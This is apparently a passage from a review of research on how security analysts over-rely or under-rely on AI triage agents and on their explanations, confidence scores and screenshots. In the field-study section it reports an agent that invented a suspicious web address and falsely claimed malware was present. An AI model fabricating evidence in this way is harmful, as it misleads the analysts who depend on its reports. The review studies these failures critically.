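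The analyst's own reading of the email could raise that figure, but not by much. Controls judged 83% of the wrongly cleared malicious emails to be malicious, but also 35% of the harmless emails that the agent had cleared. A malicious email was therefore only about 2.4 times as likely as a harmless one to look malicious to an unaided analyst. If a cleared email looked malicious, the probability that it was malicious rose from 5% to about 11%. An analyst who wanted the most points should still have accepted the benign verdict, unless the evidence against it was unusually strong.

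Copying every verdict would have earned 35 of the 40 available points. The published percentages imply that the aware group averaged about 33 and controls about 29. Copying would also have taken almost no time, and speed counted towards pay. Errors have different consequences in a real SOC. If a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for escalation falls to about 9%, so the same 11% justifies escalating. The trial's incentives may therefore have produced more acceptance than would be desirable or typical in a SOC.

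The incentives probably affected the controls as well. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) tested people on synthetic workplace emails without AI help. They missed 25.3% of phishing emails and raised false alarms on 11.2% of legitimate ones. Bono's controls missed fewer attacks (17%) but flagged about three times as large a share of harmless emails, as expected when attacks are worth four points. The emails and participants also differed, so the comparison is loose. Still, the 17% miss rate should not be taken as normal for an unaided analyst, because a more relaxed group would miss more.

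Whatever the analysts' reasons, the 46% measures how often they failed as a safeguard in this trial. Almost half of the attacks that the agent cleared also got past a professional analyst who had the evidence.

### Where the productivity gain comes from

Bono's main result is that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as controls. The gain depends on how many emails are malicious and how accurate the agent is:

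| Share of emails that are malicious | Agent's accuracy | Malicious emails found per minute, relative to controls |
|---|---|---|
| 11.8% | No errors | 6.5 times |
| 11.8% | 80% precision and recall | 5.0 times |
| 20% | No errors | 4.0 times |
| 20% | 80% precision and recall | 3.1 times |

Precision is the share of emails labelled malicious that really are, and recall is the share of malicious emails that receive that label. All four figures assume an arrangement that Bono calls "resolve-benign", in which the agent closes every email it labels benign and analysts review only those it labels malicious. In the trial, analysts reviewed every email, but Bono excluded their work on the benign verdicts from these figures. When 11.8% of emails are malicious, an unaided analyst has to open eight or nine on average to reach one attack. Under resolve-benign, the agent has already removed most of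 the harmless emails.

Bono estimates that this filtering accounts for 78% to 87% of the gain, and the verdicts and explanations for the rest. The agent saved analysts little time when they worked through the whole queue. The aware group took 50.5 minutes on average and the control group 56.9, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.471). Bono's table labels these times as seconds per email, but they must be minutes per queue, or about two minutes per email. The aware group's averages of 2.8 for a malicious email and 1.8 for a harmless one add up to about 50 over 5 malicious and 20 harmless emails.

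Malicious emails found per minute is also an incomplete measure, because it can rise while more attacks get through. Bono therefore reports F1 too, which combines precision and recall. F1 improved by 77% with a faultless agent and by 48% with the 80% agent. Most of that improvement came from fewer false alarms. With the 80% agent, recall was 70% under resolve-benign, compared with 79% for controls. After adjustment for experience, the estimated drop in recall was 4 points and not significant (p = 0.497). Bono concludes that the gains do not reduce protection, but the evidence is too weak to support this. One of the trial's research questions was whether recall would stay within about 3 points of manual work. A 4-point drop falls outside that range, and a non-significant result in groups of this size does not rule out a real drop.

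### Should the agent close benign verdicts alone?

Bono recommends resolve-benign partly because analysts tend to agree with benign verdicts anyway, so their review takes time and adds little. We can check this against the trial's results. In the trial, 95% of the agent's benign verdicts were correct. At that rate, if the agent issued 1,000 benign verdicts, 50 of the emails would be malicious.

| Who reviews the 1,000 emails | Attacks missed | Attacks caught | False alarms | Analyst time |
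|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Analysts who see the verdict | 23 | 27 | about 133 | about 31 hours |
| Analysts who do not see the verdict | 8 or 9 | 41 or 42 | about 333 | about 40 hours |

Review by analysts who can see the verdict catches 27 attacks, with about 70 minutes of work and five false alarms for each one. If following up a false alarm takes another half an hour (an invented figure), each attack caught takes between three and four hours of work. Review is worthwhile if the average missed attack would do more damage than that time is worth. Many would do none, because the employee who reported the email was already suspicious of it and the main risk is that colleagues who received the same message will fall for it. But one stolen password can do far more damage than half a day's work is worth. At this error rate, the trial's figures do not support the claim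 that review adds little.

The case for resolve-benign gets stronger as wrong benign verdicts become rarer. In Bono's original sample, 11.8% of emails were malicious. At that rate, an agent with 80% precision and recall would leave about 27 attacks among 1,000 benign verdicts. Review would catch 14 or 15 of them and take about two hours per attack caught. If the agent's recall were 95%, only about 7 attacks would remain. Review would catch about 4 of them, with roughly eight hours of work and 37 false alarms per attack caught, and the same analysts might well find more attacks elsewhere. A SOC therefore needs to know its agent's recall on its own mail before deciding whether to use resolve-benign.

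The SOC could estimate the agent's error rate by randomly checking emails that the agent judged benign, provided that analysts review them without seeing the verdict. On the trial's figures, hiding the verdict from reviewers of all 1,000 emails would catch 14 or 15 more attacks, but add about nine hours of work and 200 false alarms. The extra time and false alarms would be modest for a small sample, and the agent's verdicts would not influence the estimate. The estimate would still be somewhat low, because unaided analysts miss attacks too. They might miss more than 17% when attacks are much rarer than the one in five that Bono's controls saw.

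The product already uses resolve-benign. Microsoft states that in most organisations more than 90% of reported emails are harmless, and that the agent closes these automatically. The company has since announced the agent's general release. According to Microsoft's documentation, a preview version extends it to some cloud and identity alerts, including password spraying (trying common passwords on many accounts) and possible remote-control connections to an attacker. Bono's trial did not cover the agent's accuracy, or the quality of human review, on those alerts. The agent tags the incidents it handles and records its reasoning, and analysts can change its classification, so a SOC could reopen a sample of closed incidents.

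An agent's design can greatly affect how many attacks it misses. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested triage agents on a benchmark in which they had to retrieve the evidence for each alert themselves. Missed attacks were strongly associated with incomplete retrieval. The researchers then built an agent that commits to a conclusion, has a separate reasoning process examine it, and requires stronger evidence before closing an alert. With the same model, alerts and access to evidence, the false negative rate fell from 40.4% to 3.1%. These are the shares of attacks that analysts would not see if the agents closed alerts they judged benign without human review. The researchers still present their agent as support for analysts and recommend human review of high-impact decisions.

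### Non-experts with a language model

The agent in Bono's trial issued a fixed verdict, but people may rely differently on a language model they can question. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied this with people who were not security analysts. In a phishing task, 34 participants judged six emails, three alone and three with Llama 2, an early open model from Meta. About half of them had the model's help first. In an intrusion task, 24 people with a background in computer science judged four samples of network traffic, two alone and then two with GPT-4.

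| Task | Measure | Model alone | People alone | People with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Precision | 60% | 73% | 77% |
| Phishing | Recall | 100% | 91% | 94% |
| Intrusion | Precision | 100% | 73% | 78% |
| Intrusion | Recall | 50% | 59% | 75% |

People working with the model did better than people alone on every measure. In the phishing task, their precision rose even though the model's own precision was lower than theirs. In the intrusion task, their recall rose even though the model alone found only half the attacks. They cannot have done this by copying its answers. The model may have helped by pointing out features of the email or the traffic that people then judged for themselves. But the study used very few items, so the differences could depend on which ones each participant judged with help. In the intrusion task, everyone worked alone first, so practice may also explain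 some of the gain.

Tariq and colleagues then counted how people responded to the advice:

| Response | Phishing | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a wrong answer to match correct advice | 14 | 14 |
| Changed a correct answer to match wrong advice | 3 | 5 |
| Kept a wrong answer despite correct advice | 8 | 6 |

The advice corrected 28 answers and spoiled 8, a clear net benefit. But people received too little wrong advice for this to show that they were good at recognising it. Only 13% of the model's replies in the intrusion task were wrong, perhaps six or seven over 48 judgements, and some of those may have gone to people who were already mistaken. The five people who gave up a correct answer may therefore have been most of those who had one and were given wrong advice. A more accurate model would spoil fewer answers even if people accepted every wrong reply.

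In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment outside cyber defence, 1,592 members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of all trials, and cadets at the US military academy West Point did so in 3.9%. Those totals include trials in which the advice was correct, so the rates are not directly comparable with Bono's 46%, which covers only emails with a wrong verdict.

In the phishing task, confident wording also mattered: the odds that participants followed Llama 2's conclusion were about 4.8 times as high when it was worded firmly. One participant said the AI had changed their mind easily because they were not an expert. In the intrusion task, another participant suspected an attack and kept to that view after noticing that the model's output listed suspicious features but classified the traffic as normal. Both models are now several generations old, so these results may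 not hold for current ones.

### Students on certification-style tasks

Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, compared two focus groups of master's students with backgrounds in security. One group of 11 worked unaided, and the other 10 students could use any language model. Both groups did two easy, two medium and two hard tasks based on topics from Security+, an entry-level professional certificate.

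The group with language models did better on most easy and medium tasks. The largest gap was on a legitimate email, which 18% of the unaided group recognised as harmless, compared with 88% of those with a model. (88% cannot be a share of ten people, so some participants apparently did not answer.) On one hard question about which defence suited a threat, several students with a model chose automated response systems or deception technology, but the correct answer was sharing threat intelligence. Pekaric and colleagues link such results to over-reliance and plausible but wrong output. The study cannot confirm this, because it had no planted errors and did not establish which wrong answers came from a model.

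The students with language models also gave more uniform answers. When asked to match four defences to four threats, all of them paired spare capacity with ransomware and deception technology with long-running targeted intrusions. In the unaided group, 54.5% chose each pairing. If the model is wrong, everyone who consulted it may make the same mistake, so a second analyst using the same tool offers less protection than the SOC might expect.

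Pekaric and colleagues emphasise personal resilience most, which they measured with six questions about how well people recover from stress. Resilience scores correlated strongly with accuracy among students who had a language model (r = 0.86) and less strongly among those who did not (r = 0.49). Pekaric and colleagues suggest that resilient people make better use of language models. But the difference between the two correlations is well within what chance could produce in groups of 10 and 11. Resilience scores also hardly varied in the group with language models, with a standard deviation of less than one point on a scale from 6 to 30. These results are too weak to justify selecting or training SOC staff for resilience. Pekaric and colleagues describe the work as exploratory and note that the groups differed in resilience from the start.

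Fujs, Vavpotič and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Cybersecurity Requirements*, asked 23 postgraduate students to rank security requirements for web applications and found no significant difference between those with and without a language model. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

### What professionals have done since

Another randomised study used experienced staff. Cloud Security Alliance's *A Benchmark Study of AI Agents in the SOC* (2025) compared people who investigated simulated alerts with and without Dropzone AI's product. IT Brief UK reports that 148 people took part, and that the alliance, an industry body, analysed the data while Dropzone AI supported the project. The assisted group finished 45% to 61% faster. In a scenario involving Microsoft's identity service, it was 85% accurate, compared with 63% for the unassisted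 group, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue*. These figures are averages over whole investigations, so a group could gain 22 points and still accept most of the tool's mistakes if the tool makes few of them.

In a university field study by Banstola and colleagues, six experienced analysts used the agent on 108 real tickets between late April and July 2026. They overruled 7 of its 30 malicious verdicts, closing those tickets as benign, but left all 38 of its benign verdicts in place. One of the seven was a clear error by the agent, which reported a known malicious program as found on the machine when the alert's reference section had only linked to a page about it. The other six were matters of judgement, such as how seriously to take an attack that the firewall had already blocked. In another case, an analyst asked where a suspicious web address had come from and discovered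 that the agent had invented it.

Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts stayed alert, and the evidence supports that reading for malicious verdicts. The benign verdicts are harder to interpret because nobody independently checked them. The chance that all 38 were right would be about 14% if the agent's benign verdicts were wrong 5% of the time, as in Bono's trial, and about 68% if they were wrong 1% of the time. Analysts also chose which tickets to give the agent and may have avoided those they expected it to get wrong. The result is consistent with careful analysts using a reliable agent, but also with the pattern in Bono's trial, in which people readily accepted benign verdicts, including wrong ones.

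A trial could separate these possibilities by planting several wrong benign verdicts in each analyst's queue over multiple shifts. Thurner and colleagues called in August 2026 for a related experiment in which senior and junior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model. Chowdhury and Tanvir plan a triage study with 15 practitioners and 25 graduate students. Until such studies are published, the best estimate of how often professionals accept a wrong benign verdict comes from 56 people who each saw one such verdict.

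## Evidence that analysts reject or avoid sound recommendations

To measure under-reliance, researchers need to know which recommendations were sound. Most available studies instead measure something related, such as how often people disagree with a tool or whether they say they want one.

### The same advice under two labels

In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026) tested whether 57 master's students in computer science at two universities judged advice differently when they thought a machine had produced it. The students had three hours of lectures on threat intelligence and vulnerability assessment. The next day, each read eight shortened reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that assesses software vulnerabilities, and judged how likely attackers were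 to exploit the vulnerability in each report.

Every report came with a recommendation to rate this likelihood as medium or high. The researchers attributed the recommendation either to "A. Milliband", a senior analyst with over 15 years of experience, or to "HackHunter", an established machine learning algorithm with high accuracy scores. In half the cases they reversed the NCSC's rating, so the recommendation was wrong by the centre's standard.

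The table converts the published results for the 456 judgements into odds ratios. A figure above 1 means more disagreement with the recommendation.

| Factor | Odds of disagreeing | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label says AI | × 1.92 | 1.31 to 2.82 | 0.001 |
| Recommendation contradicts the NCSC | × 1.42 | 0.97 to 2.09 | 0.071 |
| Student has machine learning experience | × 1.14 | 0.75 to 1.72 | 0.549 |
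| Student has security experience | × 0.49 | 0.31 to 0.78 | 0.003 |

For example, if students disagreed with 35% of the recommendations labelled human, an odds ratio of 1.92 would mean they disagreed with about 51% of those labelled AI.

This is evidence of aversion to AI advice, but only indirectly of under-reliance, because half the recommendations were wrong and some of the extra disagreement may have been correct. The students were also poor at telling good advice from bad. They disagreed somewhat more often with wrong recommendations than with correct ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those with security experience accepted more advice overall, and the researchers found no sign that they were better at spotting wrong recommendations.

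The labels differed in more than the word "AI", and a student might reasonably prefer 15 years of experience to unspecified "high accuracy scores". A more serious problem is that, in the published design for the first of the two student groups, every recommendation labelled human was "medium" and every one labelled AI was "high". Students reluctant to rate a vulnerability as high would have disagreed with the AI recommendations more often even if those had been labelled human. This effect would cancel out only if the second group had the reverse arrangement and was about the same size.

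A pilot study described in Utrecht University's *How AI Shapes Our Security Decisions* also found that participants trusted identical advice less when the researchers attributed it to AI instead of a cybersecurity adviser. The participants faced everyday dilemmas, such as a suspicious email. The university's summary gives no figures.

### What an equivalence test shows

The Dutch experiment also asked students how biased each recommendation seemed. After adjustment for the other factors, the ratings for AI and human recommendations differed by only 0.005 points on a five-point scale. A non-significant result does not prove that there is no difference, because an ordinary significance test assumes this from the start. The same applies to the drop in recall in the phishing triage trial.

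An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is large enough to matter. Researchers first set a margin, the largest difference they would treat as negligible. They then run two one-sided tests to rule out differences below the margin's lower limit and above its upper limit. If both succeed, they can conclude that any difference probably lies within the margin. The overall p-value is the larger of the two.

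Van Gerwen and colleagues took their equivalence margin from drug regulators, who treat two medicines as equivalent if one measures between 80% and 125% of the other. The ratings easily met this standard, with the larger p-value about 10⁻¹². But the margin is generous for a questionnaire. If recommendations labelled human had an average rating of 3, an average from 2.4 to 3.75 for the other recommendations would count as equivalent. The regression gives a narrower range for the difference, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.13 to +0.14 points.

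The students therefore rejected AI recommendations more often without rating them as more biased. A survey only about bias would have missed this difference in rejection rates. Disagreement raised the bias rating by about 0.58 points, whichever label the recommendation carried.

### A preference for all or nothing

In the largest study of analysts' preferences, *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) surveyed 720 analysts on how people and automation should divide the work at two stages of incident response. The analysts favoured either entirely human or fully automated handling, and expressed little desire for anything in between.

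Many products are designed so that a tool prepares an action and a person approves it. An analyst who dislikes that arrangement may redo the investigation from scratch, which wastes sound advice, or approve everything without looking, which lets errors through.

The preference may also be sensible. Analysts may want to hand over routine tasks completely and do difficult ones themselves, which is close to the checking rule. Tilbury and Flowerday advise SOCs to introduce automation gradually so that analysts accept it. Their survey measured what analysts said they wanted, so it cannot show how often they would reject a correct verdict.

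### Available tools left unused

Analysts can also avoid a tool's advice by never opening the tool. This is harder to detect than rejection because it leaves no record of the correct verdicts they ignored.

Slavova and Zhauniarovich (2025), in *We Really Need the Help of AI*, studied a large international financial organisation whose cybersecurity department had AI tools and a team of data scientists who could improve them. An informal poll suggested that few employees used the tools, so the researchers interviewed 15 security analysts, data scientists and managers to find out why.

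They identified several barriers, including distrust of the tools' output, models that analysts could not interpret, worries about job security and too few ways to report problems to the developers. They proposed remedies including simpler explanations, career mentoring and closer cooperation between analysts and data scientists.

Slavova and Zhauniarovich attribute the low use mainly to human resistance and organisational problems, and less to technical limitations. These causes are hard to separate. Analysts have good reason not to use a model if they cannot see why it raised an alert and cannot get its mistakes corrected. Interviews cannot establish how accurate the tools were, so the case shows that analysts avoided them, but not necessarily that the advice they avoided was sound. The case also concerns a single organisation, and the poll was not a systematic survey.

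### Enthusiasm in a vendor-commissioned study

Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports the most favourable attitudes, from a randomised study in which 94% of participants viewed AI in cybersecurity more positively after using Dropzone AI's product. Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents* states that the company commissioned the study, which normally means paying for it. In a press release, Cloud Security Alliance (2025) describes Dropzone AI as a corporate member with no influence on the content of the Alliance's research.

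The 94% cannot describe all 148 participants, because only the group assigned to the product used it. Dropzone AI does not say how many people in that group answered. Its published percentages for the product (100, 94, 88, 82, 53, 47, 12 and 6) are all consistent with a group of 17 people, but also with some larger groups, such as 68. These participants had also rated AI at 8.3 out of 10 before they began, so the study had few sceptics to persuade.

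Accounts of the study disagree about accuracy:

| Source | First scenario: with AI and without | Second scenario: with AI and without |
|---|---|---|
| Dropzone AI | 97% and 68% | 85% and 63% |
| Virtualization Review | 97% and 86% | 85% and 81% |

The second row comes from Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025). Dropzone AI's figures are probably the intended ones, because the differences between them, 29 and 22 percentage points, match the alliance's headline gain of 22% to 29%. However, the alliance's press release assigns the 22% to the first scenario and the 29% to the second.

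Participants with and without the product were about equally confident in their conclusions, at 3.6 to 3.7 on a four-point scale. Virtualization Review presents this as a sign that the gains did not come from over-reliance, but equal confidence cannot show that because people can be just as confident in a wrong answer they copied as in one they worked out. Both scenarios used escalated alerts in which analysts had to validate a malicious finding, so the study did not test whether they would accept an incorrect benign verdict.

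### How both failures can occur together

The same analyst can over-rely and under-rely on a tool during one shift. In the phishing triage trial, the published rates imply that analysts who saw the agent's verdicts rejected about three of 23 sound ones on average and accepted one of two wrong ones. When a tool is usually right, analysts have far more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, so a count of rejected verdicts can make them look sceptical even when they accept half of its errors.

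Part of the apparent conflict comes from comparing attitudes with behaviour. The Dutch experiment measured both in the same people and found that the two diverged, at least for perceived bias and disagreement. The 720-analyst survey covers only preferences, and the phishing trial mainly covers decisions. None of these studies compares what working analysts say about a tool with what they do with its verdicts. CSIRO plans to compare logs with analysts' accounts of their experience, which could provide this comparison.

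Whether people accept a recommendation may depend as much on the setting as on their attitude. Students in the Dutch experiment had to read and assess every report anyway, so accepting the recommendation saved them little work. An analyst with a queue of alerts can avoid an entire investigation by accepting a verdict. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require an experiment that gives the same recommendations to people with and without a queue to clear.

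*Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises experiments outside SOCs in which people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person when they estimated a visual quantity, the popularity of songs or romantic attraction. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. An analyst who has already formed a view of an alert may likewise resist an automated verdict that a colleague with no view would accept.

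Van Gerwen and colleagues cite a cyber conflict scenario in which experts were averse to algorithmic intelligence unless they believed people were involved in producing it, even though the information was the same. Analysts may similarly be more willing to accept a verdict that appears in their SOC's own approved software because they assume somebody has checked it.

To measure both failures, a study has to record what people think before they see the advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, participants identified aircraft, received a recommendation, and then kept or changed their answers. The researchers varied whether the advice came from a person or an AI, how confident it was and whether it was correct. The same design with security alerts would show how often analysts abandon correct judgements and how often they keep wrong ones.

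Differences between students and professionals are another possible explanation, but the evidence conflicts. Security experience made the Dutch students more accepting, whereas some earlier research reviewed by van Gerwen and colleagues found that experience with a task makes people less willing to follow an algorithm. Knowledge of AI may also matter. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) found that it affected automation bias in a national security task given to 9,000 adults in nine countries, but machine learning experience made no significant difference among the Dutch students. None of these experiments gave students and working analysts the same security task, so they do not show whether the students' aversion would appear in a SOC.

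*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites earlier research showing that people lose confidence in an AI system faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistakes. Analysts may therefore stop using a new tool that errs in its first week, even if they would forgive a colleague for the same errors.

Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, studied how people responded to automated recommendations in a simulated SOC. Some participants checked less as the session went on, while others kept overriding the tool even after its recommendations improved. Malamas and Koutras attribute this lasting resistance to misleading recommendations early in the session. But they also state that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so early errors alone cannot explain why participants diverged. Some may have noticed errors that others missed,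 or have been more sceptical from the start. Not all participants were analysts, and the account of the method and results gives neither the number of participants nor any statistical tests.

Each participant in that study completed a single session. The Cloud Security Alliance participants rated the product favourably after using it in investigations for about an hour and a half on average. Neither study can show whether sceptics become more trusting over months of correct verdicts, or whether enthusiasts gradually stop checking, as the SOC manager interviewed by Thurner and colleagues expected.

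## Explanations, confidence scores and evidence an analyst can check

What a tool shows alongside its verdict can affect both failures. It may show why it reached the verdict, how sure it is, and the raw evidence. Each of these can help an analyst catch an error, but each can also make an error more convincing. Suppose a tool wrongly labels the university laptop's connection benign:

| The tool shows | How this can expose the error | How this can make the error more persuasive |
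|---|---|---|
| An explanation: "matches a routine software update" | The analyst knows that the university's updates come from a different server | A plausible reason leaves the analyst with no motive to open the log |
| A confidence score: "96% benign" | The score is lower than usual, so the analyst checks | The score looks high enough to skip the check |
| Raw evidence: the log entry for the connection | It names PowerShell, not the updater, as the program that connected | Genuine but incomplete records make the case look fully investigated |

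One way to explain a classifier's result is to estimate how much each part of the input contributed to it, using methods such as SHAP and LIME. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a failed login by an unknown user called "admin", where SHAP would assign a numerical weight to the username, the network address and the words "invalid user". The weights describe how the classifier behaves, so they can be accurate even when its verdict is wrong.

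Explanations can also be unstable. Dhanuka and Rastogi (2025), in *PROVEX*, added explanations to an intrusion detector that maps how programs, files and network connections on a computer affect one another. Small changes in the starting conditions of standard explanation methods could make them attribute the same alert to different events, especially when several chains of events could account for it. An analyst who sees only one of these explanations may take it for the only one. Dhanuka and Rastogi's method averages over many plausible explanations, but its final report leaves out how uncertain each one is. They evaluated how faithfully the explanations reproduced the detector's decisions and how long they took to compute, neither of which shows whether analysts would make better decisions.

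A language model's explanations are written in prose, which is easier to read but may not describe how the model reached its verdict. In the phishing triage trial, every wrong benign verdict came with a justification. No group saw the verdicts without justifications, so it is unknown how much the justifications increased acceptance.

Confidence scores can help an analyst choose what to check only if they vary with the risk of error. Suppose 10 of 1,000 benign verdicts are wrong. A tool that reports 99% confidence in every verdict is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the analyst choose. Another tool reports 99.75% for 800 verdicts, of which 2 are wrong, and 96% for the other 200, of which 8 are wrong. Its scores are equally well calibrated, and they direct the analyst to the 200 verdicts that contain 8 of the 10 errors. Chowdhury and Tanvir's simulation involved no analysts,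 so it cannot show how people read such scores.

An analyst can judge raw evidence without relying on the tool's reasoning, but the tool still chooses which evidence to show. An agent that never queries the laptop's own records could show ten genuine entries about the network connection and none about the PowerShell command.

### Four explanation styles compared

In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) tested four displays on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each participant triaged 16 simulated alerts, four with each display, and the order of the displays varied to offset practice effects. Two senior analysts had validated the correct answers beforehand.

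One display showed the tool's confidence with bars and colours. Another gave a written rationale of two or three sentences. A "what if" display, or counterfactual explanation, showed what would have changed the recommendation. For example, the alert would have had lower priority if its source had not been on a list of known threats. The combined display showed a confidence bar and let participants open a written rationale.

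| | Confidence | Written rationale | "What if" | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Average time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Self-reported trust (0 to 100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Decisions reversed | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

(Rajhans's table of results has no column headings, but the accompanying text makes the order clear.)

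Each accuracy figure is based on 96 decisions. Participants made about four more correct decisions with the combined display than with the "what if" display, a difference that was not statistically significant, and about 16 more than with the confidence display. Rajhans reports strong statistical evidence that the displays differed in accuracy, but the test result looks too strong for the data. Each participant saw only four alerts per display, so they could score only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. With ordinary chance variation in such scores, these averages would give an F statistic of about 3, at the edge of significance. Rajhans reports 18.4, which would require participants' scores to be remarkably uniform.

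The experiment also had no group that saw only the AI's verdict, so it cannot show that any of the displays is better than none. Rajhans does not state how often the AI's recommendations were wrong. If they were right for 14 of the 16 alerts (an invented figure), a participant who copied them all would score 87.5%, more than the average for any display. A display could therefore raise accuracy just by making people more willing to agree with the AI.

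The reversals are ambiguous for the same reason. Rajhans calls the 23% for the combined display "justified", but the definition counts any change of judgement after reading the explanation, including a change from right to wrong. The figures Rajhans labels "trust calibration" come from a questionnaire about how much people trust automation, so a higher score means more trust, whether or not that trust is warranted. Self-reported trust may also be a poor guide to how much people rely on the AI. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk* found that drops in reported trust did not consistently lead to matching changes in reliance.

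Participants read the written rationales quickly, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. They spent an average of 7.2 seconds per alert inspecting the explanation in the "what if" display, and 42% said they glanced at the confidence display but rarely looked at the details. Rajhans warns that 24 participants are too few for firm conclusions.

### What analysts say they want to see

Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC staff and interviewed 24 analysts (9 in tier 1, 11 in tier 2 and 4 in tier 3). During triage, interviewees wanted the suspicious details of the alert and a clear next step, and they rarely mentioned using charts of feature weights or uncertainty fields. They also wanted context, and one manager said a percentage would mean more with an explanation of how the tool produced it, such as the log data or past incidents behind a 92% score.

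Participants in a study by Rastogi and colleagues said they would accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. Rastogi and colleagues present this as a reason to improve explanations, but it is also a risk, because a wrong verdict can come with a relevant explanation and genuine evidence. The study did not test whether participants could tell a sound explanation from an unsound one.

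Rastogi and colleagues also propose a "trust-explainability curve", on which trust peaks at a moderate level of detail. They drew it by converting interview statements into trust scores and averaging the scores for each level of detail, so it summarises opinions rather than measuring behaviour. Their proposed system, CORTEX, would adjust the detail to the analyst's role. A tier 1 analyst would see a short summary and recommended steps, while more senior staff could open timelines and details of the model.

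This would suit tier 1 analysts with a busy queue, but it would give them the least evidence, even though they decide which alerts anyone else sees. Rastogi and colleagues themselves warn that these analysts may blindly trust an authoritative explanation they do not fully understand. A short summary therefore needs to include the details most likely to reveal a mistake, such as the program that opened the laptop's connection.

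Explanations that analysts ask for may still fail to help them. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Nyre-Yu and colleagues on an explainable AI tool that a SOC had deployed. Analysts made little use of it, and it did not improve their accuracy.

### Wording, emphasis and early errors

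The way a tool words its output can change how people respond, even if the evidence is the same. Malamas and Koutras logged decisions, response times and overrides in their simulated SOC, asked participants to explain their reasoning aloud at intervals, and interviewed them briefly afterwards. They report that participants, even those who had been sceptical, accepted recommendations more readily when the tool worded them assertively, and that some mentioned its tone when they explained why. Participants moved towards automatic acceptance faster when the tool frequently expressed high confidence, and looked more carefully when its confidence varied more.

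Trust changed abruptly. Participants who saw a run of correct recommendations at the start often accepted later ones almost automatically. Those who turned sceptical after an early error took cautious wording as further proof that the tool was unreliable.

These findings have weak support, partly because the study lacks participant numbers and statistical tests. Everyone also saw the same alerts, so the different wordings must have appeared on different alerts. Unless those alerts were equally clear, people may have accepted the assertive recommendations because the evidence for them was stronger. The small phishing experiment by Tariq and colleagues does support the claim about wording. Testing the claim about early errors would require a trial that randomly assigns people to see errors early or late.

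### Screenshots in the university SOC

Banstola and colleagues built an agent for a university SOC that at first reported the results of its lookups as text. The text was correct, but analysts would not accept it, and one insisted on repeating the queries by hand. Because the analysts normally attached screenshots to their own reports, the researchers made the agent's software open each source page in a browser and capture an image. The language model could have invented a text result, but it could not fake the image because it produced only text.

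Analysts used the agent for only three tickets in the four weeks before the change on 28 May 2026, but for 47.9% of the SOC's tickets in the last four weeks recorded. Growing familiarity with the agent and a better report layout in July may also have contributed to the increase. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of the tickets that had them.

A screenshot proves that a page contained certain information, but that information may be irrelevant to the case. Before the agent wrongly reported a malicious program that the alert had only linked to, it had looked the program up in VirusTotal, a service that collects reports on malicious files. A genuine screenshot of that lookup would support the wrong conclusion. Screenshots also cannot show evidence that the agent failed to retrieve. In 12 tickets, the agent's searches found nothing about the device, the user or the content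 of the traffic, and analysts filled the gap themselves.

Analysts could also rewrite the agent's instructions, such as what order to search in, when to abandon a line of enquiry and how to lay out the report. Banstola and colleagues measured how similar each draft was to the analyst's closing report. A closing report written from scratch still scored about 50%, because both texts contained the same addresses and names.

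| Instructions | Tickets | Median similarity of draft and closing report |
|---|---|---|
| Original default | 38 | 69.8% |
| Default with a new layout | 15 | 94.2% |
| Written by the analyst | 55 | 98.2% |

The new layout didn't change the agent's searches or reasoning, so analysts may have reused more text because they preferred the format and had less to rewrite, whether or not they trusted it more. Personal instructions may also reproduce an analyst's blind spots. For example, an analyst who stops searching after finding an innocent explanation can tell the agent to do the same.

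Banstola and colleagues estimate that the three heaviest users saved 30% to 50% of their time per ticket. This rests largely on what the analysts said:

| Analyst | Estimate without the agent | Recorded median with the agent | Analyst's own estimate of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 10 to 20 minutes | 9.9 minutes | Half the time |
| A3 | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a novel ticket | 7.6 minutes | About 40% |
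| A5 | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex | 20.6 minutes | 10 minutes per ticket |

A5's record shows a time saving only if most of those tickets were complex. The recorded times include interruptions, so they overstate the work involved. But analysts may have given the agent tickets it could handle quickly. The SOC had no timed records of similar tickets done by hand.

### Whether the reused output was correct

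Analysts used at least part of the agent's text in 98 of the 108 tickets (91%), but kept its verdict in 67% and its recommendation in 69%. They often kept the agent's investigation but wrote their own conclusion. In the 34 tickets where they removed the recommendation, they advised no action. They never added or strengthened a recommendation.

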